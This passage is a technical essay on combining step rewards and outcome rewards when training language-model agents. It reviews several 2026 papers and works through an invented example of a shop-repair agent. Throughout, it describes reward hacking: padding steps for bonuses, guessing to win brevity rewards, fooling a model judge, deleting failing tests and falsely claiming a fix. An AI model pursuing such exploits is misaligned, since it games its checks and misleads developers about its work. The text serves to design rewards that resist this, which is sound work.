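Step rewards can help the agent learn while successes are rare. Once it succeeds fairly often, they provide less information but still give it a reason to add unnecessary steps. Step rewards should therefore have less influence as the agent improves.

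### Weighted sums

The simplest mixture is a weighted sum:

total reward = w × outcome score + (1 − w) × step score

*Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) keeps both scores between 0 and 1, so an agent can't raise the total indefinitely by adding steps. Fixed rules set the step score by checking, for example, whether the arithmetic in a solution is right or whether evidence comes from the source the agent cited. The results of such checks are hard to dispute, but they don't measure whether a step was useful, so an agent might still raise its score with trivial sums such as 2 + 2 = 4.

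Xu and colleagues trained on outcomes alone for 50 updates, then drew w at random between 0 and 1 for each group of attempts. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, a model with about 4 billion weights answered 60.18 per cent correctly, compared with 57.73 per cent after ordinary outcome training. They added the step score late partly because outcome rewards also stop providing a training signal when every attempt succeeds. The step score can then give a higher reward to attempts with sounder working.

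The weights can matter a good deal. *CAREAgent* (2026) describes an agent that drafts clinical orders, with separate rewards for format, reasoning and the final answer. Weights of 1:3:6, in that order, gave the best answers on all three test sets. They beat equal weights by 1.0 to 4.0 points and weights of 1:6:3, which favoured reasoning, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. The paper suggests that rewarding reasoning too heavily produces reasoning that looks coherent but leads to worse answers. All three versions rewarded reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show whether rewarding answers alone would have worked as well.

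A small weight on the extra reward is not a dependable safeguard. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a reply shorter than 200 tokens. The second reward applied to the whole reply and not to each step, but it raises the same problem of an easy reward competing with a hard one. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

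| Reward | Problems solved within four attempts | Average reply, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal weights on correctness and brevity | 22.0% | 9 |
| 0.9 on correctness, 0.1 on brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Reward only if both correct and brief | 21.9% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

In the three middle rows, the model stopped working out answers and guessed. When correctness and brevity had equal weight, guessing earned a higher reward because brevity was easier to achieve. Suppose a full solution is right 91 per cent of the time and brief 10 per cent of the time, while a guess is right 10 per cent of the time and always brief. The average reward is then 1.01 for the full solution and 1.10 for the guess.

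With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the full solution would earn more on that problem, but the model also trained on problems where all its attempts were wrong, so their rewards differed only in the brevity bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards turned that small bonus into a full-sized advantage, just as it can for a small bonus for claiming success. The same weights did prevent a collapse when Li and colleagues gave this model a different extra reward, for negative answers, but the weights failed with a smaller model. So a developer can't assume that a weight that works for one model will work for another.

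### Rewards that depend on success

The rule in the last row of the table is a gate. It gives 1 for a correct and brief answer, 0.5 for a correct but long one, and 0 for any wrong answer, however short. A lucky guess can still earn a reward. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, the gate lowered accuracy by about five percentage points and made replies 44 per cent shorter. It worked better still on programming tasks with an extra reward for fast code, where the same model solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks with the gate, 59.3 per cent with correctness alone and 35.0 per cent with equal weights.

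Without the half reward for long correct answers, as in the fourth row, a careful 300-token solution earns no more than a wrong one, so training favours the occasional lucky guess.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training models, reports that a similar gate stopped an agent from earning behaviour rewards while doing its task worse. According to the paper, the gate's main weakness is that it stays shut if the agent almost never succeeds, so the agent learns nothing. The paper suggests training on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

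*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reverses the gate to handle this case. It uses step scores only when every attempt at a problem fails, and outcomes alone when some attempts succeed and others fail. Complete failure was common in its data. Before training, a model with 1.5 billion weights failed every attempt on 45.6 per cent of MATH problems, and after one pass of outcome training it still did so on 39.9 per cent.

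On the GSM8K word problems, that model scored 71.1 per cent after outcome training. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a single score combined from the steps, it scored 31.2 per cent. Using the combined score only when all attempts failed brought it back to 71.0 per cent. Their full method, which gives each step its own credit, reached 72.1 per cent.

The gate clearly protected the model from a bad step reward, but the benefit over outcome rewards alone was modest. The paper's headline improvement of about 20 per cent is an average of relative gains on six tests. The average score rose by about three percentage points, from 24.8 to 27.8, and by less than two for a model with 7 billion weights.

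The full method also adds up the scores of all later steps, so a longer failed solution may look better than a shorter one. The gate limits this incentive to problems the model can't yet solve.

### Keeping step checks separate

Step checks can also reduce an agent's credit without adding to it. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes this arrangement for an agent that does scientific and software work. An attempt is judged a success or failure by its outcome alone. A separate check detects definite errors, such as malformed output or a repeated command, and reduces the credit for the step where each occurred.

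Suppose a successful attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and its fifth step repeats a command for no reason. The check might cut that step's advantage to zero and leave the others at +0.75. In a failed attempt, every step keeps its negative advantage. Steps earn no bonus for passing the check, so the agent has no incentive to add unnecessary ones. This method doesn't help when every attempt fails.

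Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, combined several of these ideas to train agents for programming and command-line work. They divided each attempt into stages and checked whether the agent had achieved the aim of each one. The outcome counted for +1 or −1. Achieving or missing a stage's aim added or subtracted 0.5 in a successful attempt and 0.2 in a failed one:

| | Stage aim achieved | Stage aim missed |
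|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeded | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Attempt failed | −0.8 | −1.2 |

Every stage of a successful attempt therefore scores higher than any stage of a failed one. The team used the stage scores only when no attempt at a task succeeded or when at least three-quarters did, because outcomes give a less stable signal in those cases.

A language model judged some of the stages, and the team foresaw that an agent could fool it, for example by running the same test several times to look persistent. The team added automatic checks for repeated and pointless commands. These checks could lower a step's reward but never raise it.

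Their larger model completed 77.3 per cent of the tasks in TerminalBench-2.1, a set of command-line problems. Across three benchmarks, the trained models beat the models they started from by an average of 9.89 per cent. That figure includes any gain that ordinary outcome training would have produced, so it doesn't measure the benefit of the stage rewards alone.

### Changing the weight during training

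A developer can also reduce the step weight on a schedule. Zhao and colleagues did this with their video-editing agent, which did best when the weight fell to zero partway through training. *Self-Credit* (2026) applies a similar schedule to a penalty for repeated failed searches. The penalty starts strong to discourage repetition early, then weakens so the agent can explore.

Xu and colleagues did the opposite and introduced step scores after 50 updates of outcome training, so there is no settled order yet. A schedule also treats all tasks alike, even though by update 30 an agent may have mastered half its tasks and still fail every attempt at the rest. A gate like VeriGate's adjusts to each task, so it is the better default when the developer can reliably check the result.

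### Step rewards that cancel out

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles. Suppose a rider earns 1 point for each metre closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. The rider can earn 10 points on every loop that goes ten metres closer and ten metres back, without ever reaching the goal.

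Potential-based shaping removes this profit. The developer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which measures how promising the situation is. The reward for a step from s to the next situation s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount on later rewards. With γ = 1, the reward is simply the change in potential. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, riding ten metres closer earns 10 and riding back costs 10, so the loop earns nothing.

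The same cancellation happens over a whole attempt:

(Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)) + (Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The potentials in the middle cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. If the developer also sets the final potential to zero, the step rewards total −Φ(s_0), which depends only on where the attempt started. They then add the same amount to good and bad attempts from the same start, so they can't change which behaviour earns the most.

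Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999. They also showed that, without further assumptions, no other kind of added step reward is safe in every environment (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*).

It is easy to forget to set the final potential to zero. Suppose a software repair has a potential of 0.3 once the agent has reproduced the fault and 0.6 once it has a partial repair. If the agent can stop there and keep the 0.6, it may prefer a partial repair to a risky attempt at a full one. If the final potential is zero, the agent loses the 0.6 when the task ends.

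One-off bonuses lack this protection. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time milestone bonus can't accumulate like a per-step bonus, but can still change which attempts earn the most reward.

The theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the best behaviour under the original reward, so any flaws in that reward remain. If deleting a failing test is the easiest way to earn an outcome reward of 1, it still is after shaping. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn faster. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to every potential noticeably changed how well shaping worked with neural networks, though in theory it should make no difference.

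The cancellation can remove the benefit a developer wanted. If training compares the total reward from each attempt, eight failed attempts from the same starting point still get identical scores, so the agent learns nothing from shaping. To learn from the potentials, the algorithm has to credit each step for the immediate change in potential it causes. *PGPO* (2026) does this by estimating potentials from situations that recur across attempts and turning the one-step differences into advantages. The classical theorem doesn't cover this method, because it concerns rewards added to the task, not changes to how an algorithm assigns credit.

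Some developers skip shaping even when the theorem applies. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for tasks of limited length, but its experiments set every potential to zero and reward only the quality of the final result.

### A worked example: repairing an online shop

Suppose a company wants to train an agent to repair faults in its online shop. It has 2,000 old fault reports, each with the engineers' eventual repair and a set of tests. The company and all its numbers are invented.

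The company first lists the inputs to the reward and who controls each one. It controls the tests as long as it runs them on a machine the agent can't reach. The agent controls its final message, its notes and any tests it writes, so the company never accepts these without checking them. A false claim that the fault is fixed scores −1, and an admitted failure scores 0.

A short script that reproduces the fault can still serve as evidence of progress, even though the agent writes it. Such a script helps with the repair, and the company can check it by running it on the original code, where it should fail, and on the engineers' repaired code, where it should pass. This milestone is hard to fake because the agent never sees the repaired code.

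Next, the company decides what one reward covers. An episode covers one fault report and ends when the agent submits a repair or reaches 60 steps. The company tests whatever code exists at that point, so the agent doesn't lose a nearly finished repair by running out of steps. Before giving the reward, it also runs a day of recorded customer traffic through the repaired shop to catch repairs that pass the tests but crash the shop a few hours later.

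To adjust for difficulty, the company has an older model attempt every report 20 times and sorts the reports by its success rate, so the new agent cannot influence the ratings. A successful repair earns 1 whatever the difficulty, because a larger reward would not help on reports where every attempt fails. The company instead allows 32 attempts at each hard report and eight at the others. If the agent succeeds on 5 per cent of its attempts at a hard report, making 32 attempts rather than eight reduces the chance that they all fail from 66 to 19 per cent.

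The company then has to set the step weight. One engineer suggests a bonus, b, for every step that looks sensible. The agent normally takes 20 steps and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If it added 40 steps of padding, it would often run out of time, and its success rate would fall to 30 per cent. Its expected reward would be

without padding: 0.6 + 20b

with padding: 0.3 + 60b

Padding increases the agent's reward if 40b is more than 0.3, or if each step earns more than 0.0075 of the outcome reward. Even a bonus of 0.01 is too large, because the agent would earn 0.9 with padding and 0.8 without.

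A bonus below 0.0075 may not be safe either. Suppose the first ten padding steps reduce the success rate only from 60 to 58 per cent. Each of them lowers the agent's expected outcome reward by 0.002, so with a bonus of 0.005 per step the agent gains by adding those ten, even though it would lose by adding all 40. On reports where every attempt fails, padding doesn't lower the outcome reward.

The company therefore rejects the bonus for every step. It gives a milestone reward of 0.2 for a valid script, once per attempt, and only when no attempt at that report succeeds. This reward is too small to make up for a false claim. The company also removes the positive credit from any step that repeats a command for no reason. To find out whether the milestone reward helps, it trains a second copy of the agent without that reward.

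The company also keeps some checks out of the reward. It withholds 30 per cent of the tests for each report and sets aside 200 reports that the agent never trains on. Each month, engineers grade 50 repairs for clarity and fit with the rest of the code, without knowing which version of the agent wrote each one.

Finally, it writes down how each kind of failure would show up:

| Failure | Sign | First response |
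|---|---|---|
| Padding | Steps per attempt rise, but success does not | Find which reward the extra steps earn and remove it |
| Stopping at the milestone | More valid scripts, but no more repairs | End the milestone reward |
| Neglect of unmeasured quality | Repairs pass more tests, but engineers' grades fall | Add the missing quality to the final check |
| Gaming the tests | Results improve on rewarded tests but not on held-back ones | Read the repairs, fix the tests and restart from an earlier copy |
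| Neglect of hard reports | The average rises, but success on hard reports does not | Make more attempts, or start the agent partway through a repair |
| False reports | More final messages contradict the tests or the log | Check more messages before rewarding them |
| Working to the limit | Many attempts end just before step 60 | Compare results with a longer limit |

After each response it looks at every row again, since closing one route to a high reward can make another more attractive.

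### Choosing a mixture for other tasks

The shop suits an outcome reward because old tests make results easy to check. For other tasks, the choice depends on how hard it is to check the result, how hard it is to judge a step, how long the task is, and whether harm can appear after the reward.

Chen and colleagues found that longer tasks generally call for more feedback on steps. But those steps are often hard to judge. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can't take back an email it has sent or a file it has deleted, so a developer can't always replay a step many times to see what follows.

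Oh and colleagues propose a cheap alternative for models that have already been through reinforcement learning. It compares how probable an action is under the trained model and under the earlier version:

step score = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

where β is a scaling constant. A positive score means that training made the action more likely. They used these scores to choose among finished attempts, predict failures and find the step where an attempt went wrong. Using them as a training reward would be riskier, because the scores would probably repeat any mistakes in the reward that shaped the model.

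The recommendations in this table combine evidence from different settings, so a developer should treat each one as a first design to test.

| Checking the result | Judging steps | Length | Late harm | Mixture to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Cheap or costly | Short | Unlikely | Outcome reward alone, with any spare money spent on more attempts |
| Cheap | Cheap | Long | Unlikely | Outcome reward, with step scores only when every attempt fails |
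| Cheap | Costly | Long | Unlikely | Outcome reward, with more attempts at hard tasks or a start partway through a correct solution |
| Costly | Cheap | Short or long | Unlikely | Step scores that don't grow with the number of steps, plus full checks of a random sample of results |
| Cheap at first, but incomplete | Cheap | Short or long | Likely | Outcome reward after a simulated period of use, or approval of each step by an overseer who doesn't see later results |
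| Costly | Costly | Long | Likely | Training on expert examples, with people approving risky actions, until a trustworthy reward exists |
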